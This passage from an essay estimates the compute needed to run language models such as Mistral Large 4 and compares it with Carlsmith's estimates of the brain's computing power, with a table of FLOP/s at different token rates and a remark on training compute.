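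The size of these models gives an estimate of the compute needed to run them. Most companies keep the size of their best models secret, but the size of Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4 is known. Like many recent models, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 49 billion. Each of these active parameters takes a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. The compute needed per second then depends on how many tokens the model writes per second.

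| Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Share of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (about the speed of speech) | 4 × 10¹¹ | 0.04% |
| 100 | 10¹³ | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁵ | 100% |

These figures leave out the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which can add a lot in a long document. The most capable models may also be much larger. Even a model with ten times as many active parameters, writing 100 tokens per second, would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain.

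Models that do skilled work with far less computation are some evidence against the highest estimates for matching the brain. Suppose matching the brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, and a model running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s can do a day's programming. Either programming uses only a ten-millionth of the brain's capacity, or the brain uses ten million times as much computation on it as the task requires. The second is possible, since neurons evolved for other purposes, but it would make 10²¹ a very poor guide to what a machine needs. The tasks that models still fail at could need much more computation, so the argument gets stronger only as models learn to do more of what people do.

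The brain has been less useful as a guide to training. Grok 4's training used 500 lifetimes' worth of brain computation, which suggests that current methods get much less out of each operation than a child's brain does, unless Carlsmith's median estimate is far too low. We can't work out from the brain's computing power how many more lifetimes those methods would need to reach human-level AI, or whether a better method would need only one.
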